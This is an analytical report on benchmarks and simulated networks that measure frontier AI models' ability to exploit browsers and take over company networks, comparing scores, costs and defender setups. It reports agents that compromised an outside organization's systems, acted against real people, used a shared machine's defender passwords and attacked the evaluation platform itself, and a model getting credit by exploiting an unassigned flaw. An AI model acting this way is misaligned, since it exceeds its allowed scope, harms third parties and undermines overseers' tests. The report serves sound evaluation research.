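Three other models triggered some of the flaws but got no further. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one vulnerability when it used Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool, in an attempt that cost $17.80. No other publicly available model achieved code execution on any vulnerability, while Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18.

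These results support the argument about the heap sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on more vulnerabilities than GPT-5.5 did, but never escaped it. If the test had stopped at control inside the sandbox, Gemini would have looked better than GPT-5.5.

Lee and Brumley suggest that ExploitGym's default setting, with protections off, roughly corresponds to reaching that stage, but the match is loose. In ExploitGym, Gemini exploited only two of the 185 V8 vulnerabilities even with protections off. It also worked from different information there and often gave up early.

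Defenses-off results are still useful. If ExploitGym had kept its protections on and recorded only success or failure, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model with no knowledge of exploits. Turning the protections off showed that it could write some exploits, though none worked with the protections on. ExploitBench can detect partial ability with defenses on because it gives credit for intermediate steps. But its grading had to be built into V8 itself, and it covers far fewer vulnerabilities than ExploitGym, all in a single type of target.

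Lee and Brumley describe their setup as the configuration found in real life, and Epoch AI describes it as the default release version of V8 with its protections enabled. This is accurate for the engine, but ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, without Chrome's process sandbox. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful real-world attacks. An attacker would also have to make the exploit work without knowing the exact software version, avoid security tools and keep control of the machine afterwards.

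On the 18 vulnerabilities where Mythos Preview achieved code execution, it typically succeeded in two of its three attempts. These results come from a different benchmark, but they suggest that some of the exploits that did not recur in ExploitGym's single rerun might have worked on another try.

### Newer models

Scores on both benchmarks rose quickly. The results below are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. OpenAI lists Anthropic's two Mythos models under the name Fable, but explains that the ExploitGym scores come from the Mythos versions, which have fewer safeguards.

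| Model | ExploitBench score | ExploitGym success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not reported | 30.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not reported | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

Anthropic likewise reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on both tests.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ExploitBench gives a model full marks for a vulnerability if it achieves code execution in any of five attempts, and otherwise partial marks for the steps it completes. Astra's 100% therefore means that it achieved code execution in all 41 tasks. Sol's 78.5% includes partial marks, so it is not the share of tasks in which Sol achieved code execution. Neither score is directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41.

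The ExploitGym scores are not comparable with the original ones either. OpenAI ran its own models without a time limit, on a revised version that has 869 tasks and keeps the test environment offline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an earlier incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised another organization's systems. OpenAI published one success rate for each model and no comparison with the protections on, so there are no survival shares for this generation. Mythos Preview's 29% would be a poor estimate for these models, because the share varied so much among the original ones.

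OpenAI also suspected that prior knowledge contributed to Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, because the vulnerabilities were public and Astra may have learned about them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but achieved code execution with a different flaw from 2024 that it recalled. ExploitGym uses a judge to catch such substitutions. ExploitBench has no equivalent check on successful code execution, so Astra got full credit.

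OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The fall from 100% suggests that familiarity had helped, but the new test also included official releases of Chrome for Linux and was probably harder. Some of the vulnerabilities may not be exploitable.

Sol scored low partly because of the 300-turn limit, and its score rose to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the restrictions. By contrast, Lee and Brumley had concluded that running out of turns was not the main reason the earlier public models got stuck. Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test and used them in its attacks.

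Another OpenAI experiment came closer to a before-and-after test on a complete browser. The company asked Astra to find vulnerabilities for itself in a widely used browser, with up to 64 subagents (extra copies of the model working in parallel) and no technical guidance from people. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. OpenAI's experts then realized that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

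In that case, the model succeeded with or without the protections, though their absence saved it some work. This is only one example, and OpenAI did not identify the browser or the protections. In its own tests of Astra, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

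## The Last Ones: a simulated company network with nobody defending it

A working browser exploit gives an attacker control of one computer. To take over a company's network, the attacker still has to find out what else is on it, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the systems that matter. AISI's first two cyber ranges measure how much of this a model can do by itself when nobody is trying to stop it.

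### How the two ranges work

The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections of a network that an administrator can isolate from one another. The attack has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without credentials, so it has to find weaknesses, steal logins and move through the network to a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

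The model starts in roughly the position of someone who has plugged a laptop into a network socket in the company's lobby and has no passwords.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The model has to get through office-style IT before it reaches the controls.

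In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks a security company for helping to design and build its ranges. The builders planted a complete route through the network, whereas an attacker on a real network has no guarantee that one exists.

AISI scores a run by how many steps the model completes. This partial credit helps compare models that never finish. But the steps come in order, so a model that gets stuck early cannot show how it would have done on later ones. Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower failed in the IT section, before the model reached the industrial equipment, and AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment. A stall is also hard to interpret because the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan.

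The steps also differ in difficulty. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites figures from AISI's paper on the design of the ranges. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that Bowley says a human would need for the whole attack.

The budget of 100 million tokens per run had a large effect on the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have produced no completed attacks. AISI also found that tasks that take a skilled person longer generally require more computation from a model, so a tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

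### Results from April to July 2026

Before April 2026, no model had finished either range. Opus 4.6, the best model on The Last Ones until then, completed 16 steps on average, and Bowley reports that its individual runs completed between 11 and 22.

Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps across all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 18 steps for each of the other seven:

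(220 − 96) ÷ 7 ≈ 17.7

In its failed runs, Mythos Preview typically got only a little further than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the improvement came from the three runs it completed, in which it got past the point where the others stopped.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the next model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder reported 2 complete runs out of 10, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, later gave the figure as 3 out of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI noted that large improvements do not always require a newly named model.

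Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten fit a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six fit a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range that no earlier model had completed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They judged it significantly weaker than the leading models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. But it completed the attack once in ten attempts, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network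 attack* reports, and Moonshot later published the model's weights.

A little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to finish the range and restricted access to it, Moonshot released a model that could sometimes finish it too, and that anyone would soon be able to download. Moonshot's model succeeded in only one attempt out of ten, compared with six for Anthropic's, but an attacker who downloads it can keep trying without any company monitoring their use.

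In December, AISI reported that two later OpenAI models had taken over a network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

### What "small, weakly defended" means

In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. Each of these conditions reflects a design choice in The Last Ones.

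The network had only about 20 machines. A large company may have thousands, which could give an attacker more false trails and more places to get lost. It may also have more forgotten accounts and badly configured servers, which could make an attack easier. The Last Ones cannot show which effect would matter more.

"Weakly defended" refers to the absence of active defenders and security tools. In May AISI called the same networks "undefended", which is more accurate if it means nobody was watching. But the model still had to steal credentials and cross between subnets, so it did face some obstacles.

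The designers made the systems vulnerable on purpose, but real networks also contain chains of mistakes. In a separate project, AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. For under £150 in tokens, one model found five steps that an ordinary user could combine to reach other people's data. Nobody had planted this weakness. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

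Here, "autonomously" means that the model chose its own actions during the run without human help. AISI had explicitly directed it to attack and had connected it to the network. The result is therefore evidence about what a person could do with the model, not about whether the model would start an attack by itself.

The condition about access is there because the test starts with a foothold on the network. Outside the test, someone would have to get onto the network first, perhaps by tricking an employee into opening a malicious file. Bowley argues that attacks on people remain the most common and successful kind, and that weak passwords and unpatched software are still among the biggest threats to most organizations. This is a reason not to treat The Last Ones as a complete attack, but it also means that attackers often get the kind of access the test assumes.

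The wording includes "at least" because a larger token budget would probably have produced better results. It omits how often the model succeeded, so a reader who saw only the word "capable" would not know that seven of the ten April attempts failed.

The absence of defenders in the test matters little for judging the risk to a small business with poor security and nobody monitoring its network, because that business has no defenders either. The test is much less informative about a bank with a security team on duty all night. AISI made a similar distinction, writing that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

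### Why the range reveals little about stealth

An attacker can map a network quickly by contacting every machine on it and seeing which ones respond. Trying a long list of passwords is also quick. Both methods are noisy, meaning they leave unusual traffic or failed logins that security software can detect. A more patient attacker might contact a few machines an hour, or wait for an employee to log in before copying their credentials.

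In The Last Ones, the patient approach had no advantage because alerts had no consequences. The noisy approach would complete the same steps with fewer tokens, so it would be the sensible choice.

This makes the model's behavior hard to interpret. If Mythos Preview scanned every machine at once, it may have been unable to work more quietly, or the test may have given it no reason to. If it did work quietly, that would not show that it could keep doing so while a security team was looking for it. To find out, testers would have to penalize detection, for instance by ending the run when a defender notices the intruder, and then see whether the model changed its methods and still succeeded.

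The missing penalty could matter a great deal in an attack this long. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders had a 1% chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps. The attacker would get to the end undetected about 72% of the time. With a 5% chance at each step, the figure falls to 19%:

0.99³² ≈ 0.72

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

In a real attack, some steps would carry more risk than others, and an alert would have no effect if nobody read it. But a small difference in how noisy a model is can turn a likely success into a likely failure, and The Last Ones does not estimate that difference.

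### Would a human expert be cheaper?

Bowley objected that, according to AISI's own data, an experienced person would do the same job more cheaply and reliably than Mythos Preview. The estimate started from Opus 4.6, whose best run had cost about $80 and taken around ten hours. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token. Bowley added a further allowance for the harder steps near the end and arrived at about $880 per run. With three successes in ten attempts, the cost of each success would be:

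$880 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $2,930

Bowley gave a range of roughly $2,900 to $3,500. An expert working for 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour would cost around $1,750 to $2,650, and Bowley assumed the expert would succeed the first time.

Dividing by the success rate was the right approach. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the same measure, which Irregular proposed and called "cost per success". It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, so a cheap but unreliable model doesn't look like better value than it is. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, cost only $1.19. But the model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI did not report that it ever completed the attack.

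The numbers Bowley used were less sound. AISI's posts estimate the human time at 20 hours, which raises the expert's bill to between $2,500 and $3,800 and by itself makes the two costs about equal.

The $880 estimate also looks too high. Bowley assumed that Mythos Preview would use more tokens than Opus 4.6 to get through the later steps, but AISI limited both models to 100 million tokens per run. AISI estimated that a run of that length costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At five times the price, it would cost about $425 with Mythos Preview, assuming a similar mix of tokens read and written. The table shows how this changes the comparison.

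| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Bowley's figures | $880 | 3 in 10 | about $2,930 |
| Mythos Preview, with the token limit applied | $425 | 3 in 10 | about $1,420 |
| Later Mythos Preview checkpoint, same price | $425 | 6 in 10 | about $710 |
| Human expert, 14 hours | $1,750–2,650 | assumed certain | $1,750–2,650 |
| Human expert, 20 hours | $2,500–3,800 | assumed certain | $2,500–3,800 |

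On these estimates, the model was probably cheaper than the expert in April, and by May it cost less than a third as much. The human figures are uncertain too, because the 20 hours is an estimate and Bowley had no measured success rate for people attempting the range.

Models have since become even cheaper relative to human experts. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's hardest range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. That time wasn't typical, but the network was much harder than The Last Ones, and the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. At Bowley's lower hourly rate, $50 would pay for 24 minutes of an expert's time.

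Bowley's point about reliability still matters where there are defenders. In an undefended range, a failed attempt only uses up tokens, and the tester can start again on a fresh copy of the network. In a real company, a failure may alert the security team, who can then remove the intruder and block the route they used. Failing seven times in ten would be a serious problem for someone determined to get into one particular bank, but less of a problem for a criminal with a thousand possible victims.

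The comparison also assumes that the attacker could hire the expert. A company hiring a security tester can choose between a person and a model on price. A criminal may not know anyone with the right skills who is willing to risk prison, and an expert cannot work on ten networks at once. A model that costs as much as an expert would still give that criminal a new opportunity.

### When undefended ranges stop telling models apart

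AISI warned in April that, as models improved, ranges without defenses would "no longer be challenging enough to discriminate" between the strongest ones. Two models that complete all 32 steps in nearly every run get nearly the same score, even if one could also evade a security team and the other would be caught within minutes.

By July, the leading American models were close to that limit, averaging 28.5 steps. The Last Ones could still separate them from Kimi K3 and track weaker models. AISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with public weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. But the range had little room left to show which of the strongest models was most dangerous, or how much better the next one would be.

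An easy range can also hide differences between models before their scores reach the maximum. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed three runs and GPT-5.5 completed two, and both averaged about 22 steps. On ExploitBench, where the target's protections were on, Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5. The tests measure different skills, and The Last Ones may not require exploits as difficult as those in ExploitBench. Still, someone who saw only the range results would have thought the two models were about equally good at hacking.

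AISI has had the same problem with its simpler hacking tasks. It uses them to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. AISI found that success rates without the limit were too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

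Keeping the token limit low preserves some difference between models but makes the test less like a real attack, since an attacker can buy more tokens. Adding defenses makes the test harder in a way real attackers would also experience. AISI chose to add defenses in its later ranges, with plans for monitoring, software that checks individual computers for signs of intrusion, and a response during the attack.

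## Simulated networks with monitoring and defenders added

In 2026, RAND, an American research organization, also called for hacking tests to include defenders, after AI agents had solved challenges that nearly everyone in an earlier RAND experiment had failed.

That experiment was a randomized trial commissioned by AISI and reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants had access to 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. But most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

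In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself instead of only advising a person. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

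No novices took part in this second study, so the claim in its title is an inference from how little expertise the prompts required. The models were also newer than those in the trial, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from letting the AI act on its own.

In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. On a well-run network, someone might have removed what the first model left. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that tests on passive systems were becoming too easy and left out the help AI could give defenders. They recommended adding defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledged that such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

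### What to measure besides completion

A model that reaches a customer database and loses its access ten minutes later gets the same count of completed steps as one that stays there unnoticed for a month.

A defended range should record the alerts an attack raises and the time to detection, from the attacker's first action until a defender recognizes the intrusion. It should also record the time to response, from detection until the defender contains or removes the attacker, and what the attacker achieved before then. Detection after an hour is early enough to stop an attack that takes a day, but too late if the attacker copied the database in the first twenty minutes.

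Ordinary activity can cause false alarms, as when employees mistype passwords or administrators run unusual programs, so an intruder is much easier to spot on a network without users. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes tests of automated defenders with and without simulated users, in which defensive actions carried a cost. Human operators were the best at avoiding false alerts, which kept their overall costs low.

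### Decoys and antivirus software

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark that includes some of these obstacles. It has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 of the machines were on the intended attack routes, and the rest were decoys or supporting services. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had an AI agent acting as a defender that reacted to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins. The models started outside each network and had to break into the first machine themselves.

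Each model had three attempts per network, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours. The table shows the average share of tasks completed, first with only the entry point's address and then with detailed hints about the network and its weaknesses.

| Model | No hints | Detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.2% | 16.2% |
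| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 13.0% |

Liu and colleagues did not report success rates for the same network with its defenses on and off, so the survival share can't be calculated. Models also scored low because they wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness and often failed to search a captured machine for information that would have led them to the next one. The improvement with hints suggests finding the route was a large part of the difficulty.

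The models repeatedly set off honeypots (decoy services that ordinary users have no reason to touch) and left warnings in the logs. When antivirus software deleted a program that a model had planted, the model could alter the program and quickly regain access, so the antivirus software only delayed the attack. But a security team reading the logs would have had several chances to notice the attack.

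The models may have been noisy partly because of their instructions. The prompt told them to "iterate aggressively", capture as many machines as they could and use as much of their step budget as possible. The scoring counted captured machines and did not deduct points for alerts. Noise could still hurt a model by prompting a simulated defender to interfere, but the paper does not report how often one did. As with The Last Ones, the results show that the models were noisy but do not establish that they were unable to be quiet.

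### Defenders that respond during the attack

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network first with no defender and then against an AI defender. The defender tightened the network's settings and watched its logs. During the attack, it could also change passwords, block addresses or isolate machines, which might close a route that had been open at the start.

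On a simulated network of 30 machines, the unopposed attacker captured 20 of 30 hidden strings in an hour-long session. The attacker captured between 18 and 21 when a defender guarded a single machine, and none when one defender controlled every machine. The computing bill for defending every machine was as low as $1.31.

That defender had set the firewalls so strictly that every server became unreachable, which would have cut off a real company's website and email. The score counted only captured strings, so a defender could have done equally well by disconnecting the network. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time, required defenders to keep their services available and noted that few tests did so.

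Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two professional training ranges. One imitated a technology company, and the other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency with separate, better-divided networks. The defender had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator passwords. The defender was Opus 4.6 in some runs and alias2-mini in others. Alias2-mini is a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

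| Network | Defender | Machines captured | Attack time | Time to detection | Time from detection to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min | – | – |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min | about 2 h | never contained |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min | about 20 min | never contained |
| Two organizations | None | 16 | about 48 h | – | – |
| Two organizations | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min | 32 min | 16 min |
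| Two organizations | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min | never detected | never contained |

Time to detection alone would be a poor guide to how well these defenses worked. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker about six times faster than Opus (the paper reports ten times), but it changed no passwords and locked itself out of the network in the fourth hour. The attacker captured as many machines as it did with no defender. On the other network, alias2-mini never detected the attack and put its firewall rules on its own computer. The network held anyway, mainly because it already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

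Opus slowed the attacker on the company network by changing passwords before the attack began. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained one of the new administrator passwords. The attacker read the logs and took control of the network.

The defenders' effect is also smaller than the table suggests. The undefended attack on the two organizations took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended attacks lasted less than seven hours. In its first undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker captured only three machines. A drop from three machines to none is a fairer measure of the defenders' effect than a drop from 16 to none, although the researchers stopped the defended runs only after the attacker had made no significant progress for a long time.

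Similarly, the 11 machines captured on the company network came from the better of two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker captured six, partly because some workstations crashed. It also captured six when Opus defended the network. Each combination of network and defender was run only once, so luck could account for much of the difference.

### Twenty more defended attacks

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same two ranges, adds more runs, but all of them had defenders. The researchers told Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups linked to governments. By their count, the attacker won all ten runs on the company network and none of the ten on the other range. Defenders took between eight minutes and more than two hours to detect an attack, and in three runs they never did.

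Balassone and colleagues concluded that the network's layout alone determined who won. But the extent of the damage on the company network also depended on the defender. Against Opus, the attacker captured an average of 4.6 machines, compared with 9.8 against alias2-mini:

(6 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 8) ÷ 5 = 4.6

(12 + 6 + 11 + 10 + 10) ÷ 5 = 9.8

Labeling each run a win or a loss hides this difference, and the labels were not entirely consistent. An attack that captured two machines on the company network counted as a win for the attacker, but one that captured two on the other network counted as a successful defense because the break-in happened after the defender's session had ended. Reporting how many machines were captured, and when, would have avoided the problem.

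In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker took over the defenders' management software and used it to control other machines. Security tools have wide access to a network, so adding them to a range can also give the attacker a valuable new target.

### Monitoring on a system built for real use

In the AISI project mentioned earlier, where a model found an unplanned five-step route to other people's data, the institute's engineers were searching a staging copy of their own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the copy was separate from the live platform and held no real data, but had the same defenses and detection systems. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access.

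A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud platform and had sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the more aggressive behavior, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials. If AISI had used only the basic system, the agent would have looked stealthy. Anyone claiming that a model avoided detection therefore needs to specify what monitoring was in place.

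Surrounding defenses also changed how serious the flaws were. Models reviewing the platform's source code reported many "high" or "critical" problems, but an experienced engineer found that a lot of these were less serious or impossible to exploit in practice, in some cases because another part of the system already blocked the attack.

A real system is harder to use as a test because nobody knows how many flaws it contains, so evaluators cannot calculate a completion rate from a model's findings. Once engineers fix the flaws, the next model also faces a different system. AISI was looking for flaws to fix, and did not report times to detection or response, or describe defenders trying to stop the agent. A range is better for comparing models because it is easier to reset and repeat. The cloud project is better evidence that ordinary monitoring can miss an attack.

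### Choosing a defender

A test described as having "defenses on" may still be unrealistic. If the defender is too weak, the result will be close to that of an undefended test, but readers may think the model beat a competent security team. For example, beating the alias2-mini defender that locked itself out of the company network would be poor evidence of that.

A defender can also be too strong. If testers give it powers that few companies would allow, a dangerous model may look harmless. Opus knew that its job was to stop an attack, had administrator access to everything and did not have to make sure employees could keep working. A real security team has had more than 30 minutes to prepare, but it doesn't know when an attack will come and may need a manager's permission to shut down a server.

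Some differences between AI and human defenders are harder to classify as strengths or weaknesses. An AI defender can read logs all night without tiring, but it may repeat a mistake on every machine within minutes. Human defenders are slower but may know that a strange login belongs to a traveling colleague. Results against one kind of defender may not hold against the other.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in using AI on both sides, because the defender will improve along with the attacker, so the test will stay difficult. This helps with comparing models, but it could hide a growing risk. If both sides improve equally, the attacker's success rate may stay the same even as the attacker becomes far more dangerous to a company whose defenses have not changed. To track that risk, testers would need to keep at least one defender fixed from year to year.

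The attacker's behavior also affects the result. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it still set off thousands of alerts, so they thought their study probably overestimated how well the defenders would detect a real intruder. Newer models may set off fewer alerts. Irregular now tests evasion as a separate category, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once in a suite covering evasion and two other areas.

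Testers also have to keep the attacker and defender separate. In one early run of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker found the defender's instructions, including the administrator passwords, on a computer they shared and used them to bypass the defenses. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. When the researchers blocked attackers from their intended targets, some attacked the platform running the simulation until the researchers explicitly ruled it out of bounds.

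## Zero Energy: a hardened network, but no one watching

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The designers had secured this network much better than The Last Ones and had not planted a way in. But as before, no defenders were there to notice or stop the attack.

### The network and the task

Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Thesis9 reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC gave advice and helped review its security design.

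Zorz (2026) describes the protections in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, drawing on AISI's technical report. The designers divided the company's Windows computers and accounts into three "forests", one each for corporate work, management and research. Forests are separate parts of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what, and control of one does not automatically give control of the others. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic to make messages harder to forge or read. Automated endpoint protection software checked individual machines for signs of intrusion.

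Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no account there. To succeed, it had to recover the password hash of the built-in administrator account for the research systems. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can often use to log in to Windows computers without knowing the password. AISI gave the models this goal but no advice on how to reach it.

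### What was missing

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Endpoint protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was there to investigate alerts and respond. The simulated company also had no real users and no cloud systems. AISI noted that a network without cloud services is unusual today, because most organizations rely on them for logins and security tools.

Windows' virtualization-based security was also off, because it did not work well on the range's computers, which were virtual machines. It keeps sensitive data in an isolated part of a computer's memory, where its Credential Guard feature protects password hashes. Its absence could matter a good deal, since the test's goal was to steal a hash. But Credential Guard does not protect the account database on the servers that check logins, and the models could also have found the administrator's hash there, so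 it is hard to know how much the missing protection helped them.

The systems also lacked security updates from September onward. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The systems were therefore more than two months out of date, and many real companies are at least that far behind.

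The models also benefited from an error in the router's settings. AISI had meant them to start outside the company's defenses and first break into one of its outward-facing machines, but the error let them skip this stage. A model could forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and use them to reach protected internal services and the servers that check logins. Because of this access, AISI treated the test as one of assumed compromise, although the models still had no username or password.

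The models had no internet access, which put them at a disadvantage compared with a real attacker, who could look up documentation or download more tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access after agents in an earlier cyber test acted against real people. It had also begun monitoring its tests in real time. This monitoring is meant to keep models within the limits of a test, so it did not protect the simulated company.

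### The results

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the model did not cause the problem. Counting it as a failure would still give 11 successes in 12 runs.

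The most widely reported figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run. Its median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. That run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI allowed for each attempt on The Last Ones.

Both Astra models had perfect records, so they differed only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much.

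A perfect record over 12 runs does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 12:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 78%, because any lower rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the bound is about 76%.

These bounds apply only to this network and this setup. AISI ran all 12 attacks against one simulated company, so they could all have depended on the same weakness, just as nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes against Firefox relied on two bugs. If so, the model might succeed every time on Zero Energy and fail every time on a similar network without that weakness.

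### The comparison with an older model

People could use the result to support three claims. The first is that the new models are better at hacking than the old one. The second is that, once inside a hardened network, they can find routes through it that nobody planted. The third, and most alarming, is that they can break into a defended company from outside.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is strong evidence that the new models are better. All three models faced the same network with their safeguards off, and all had the benefit of the router error and the missing security team, so these conditions can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed.

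Luck is not a plausible explanation either. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, there would be 455 ways to distribute three failures among its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12. In only one of them would Sol get all three failures:

(15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 455

Sol, which EconoTimes calls the "control model", never took over Zero Energy even though it was already a capable hacker, so the range was hard despite the router error. On a set of short tasks, Irregular found that Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both.

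Sol's results would also have been hard to interpret without the Astra models' results. Unless designers plant a route into a range, they may not know whether one exists, and a model might fail because there is no way in. The Astra models' successes rule out that explanation for Zero Energy, although a larger budget might still have helped Sol.

This is also a cleaner measure of recent progress than a comparison with The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview first completed in April, because AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't quantify the difference. OpenAI released Sol in July and announced GPT-6 Astra in September, so its models went from never succeeding to always succeeding on the same network in about two months. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result does not show whether OpenAI is ahead.

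### Finding a route that nobody planted

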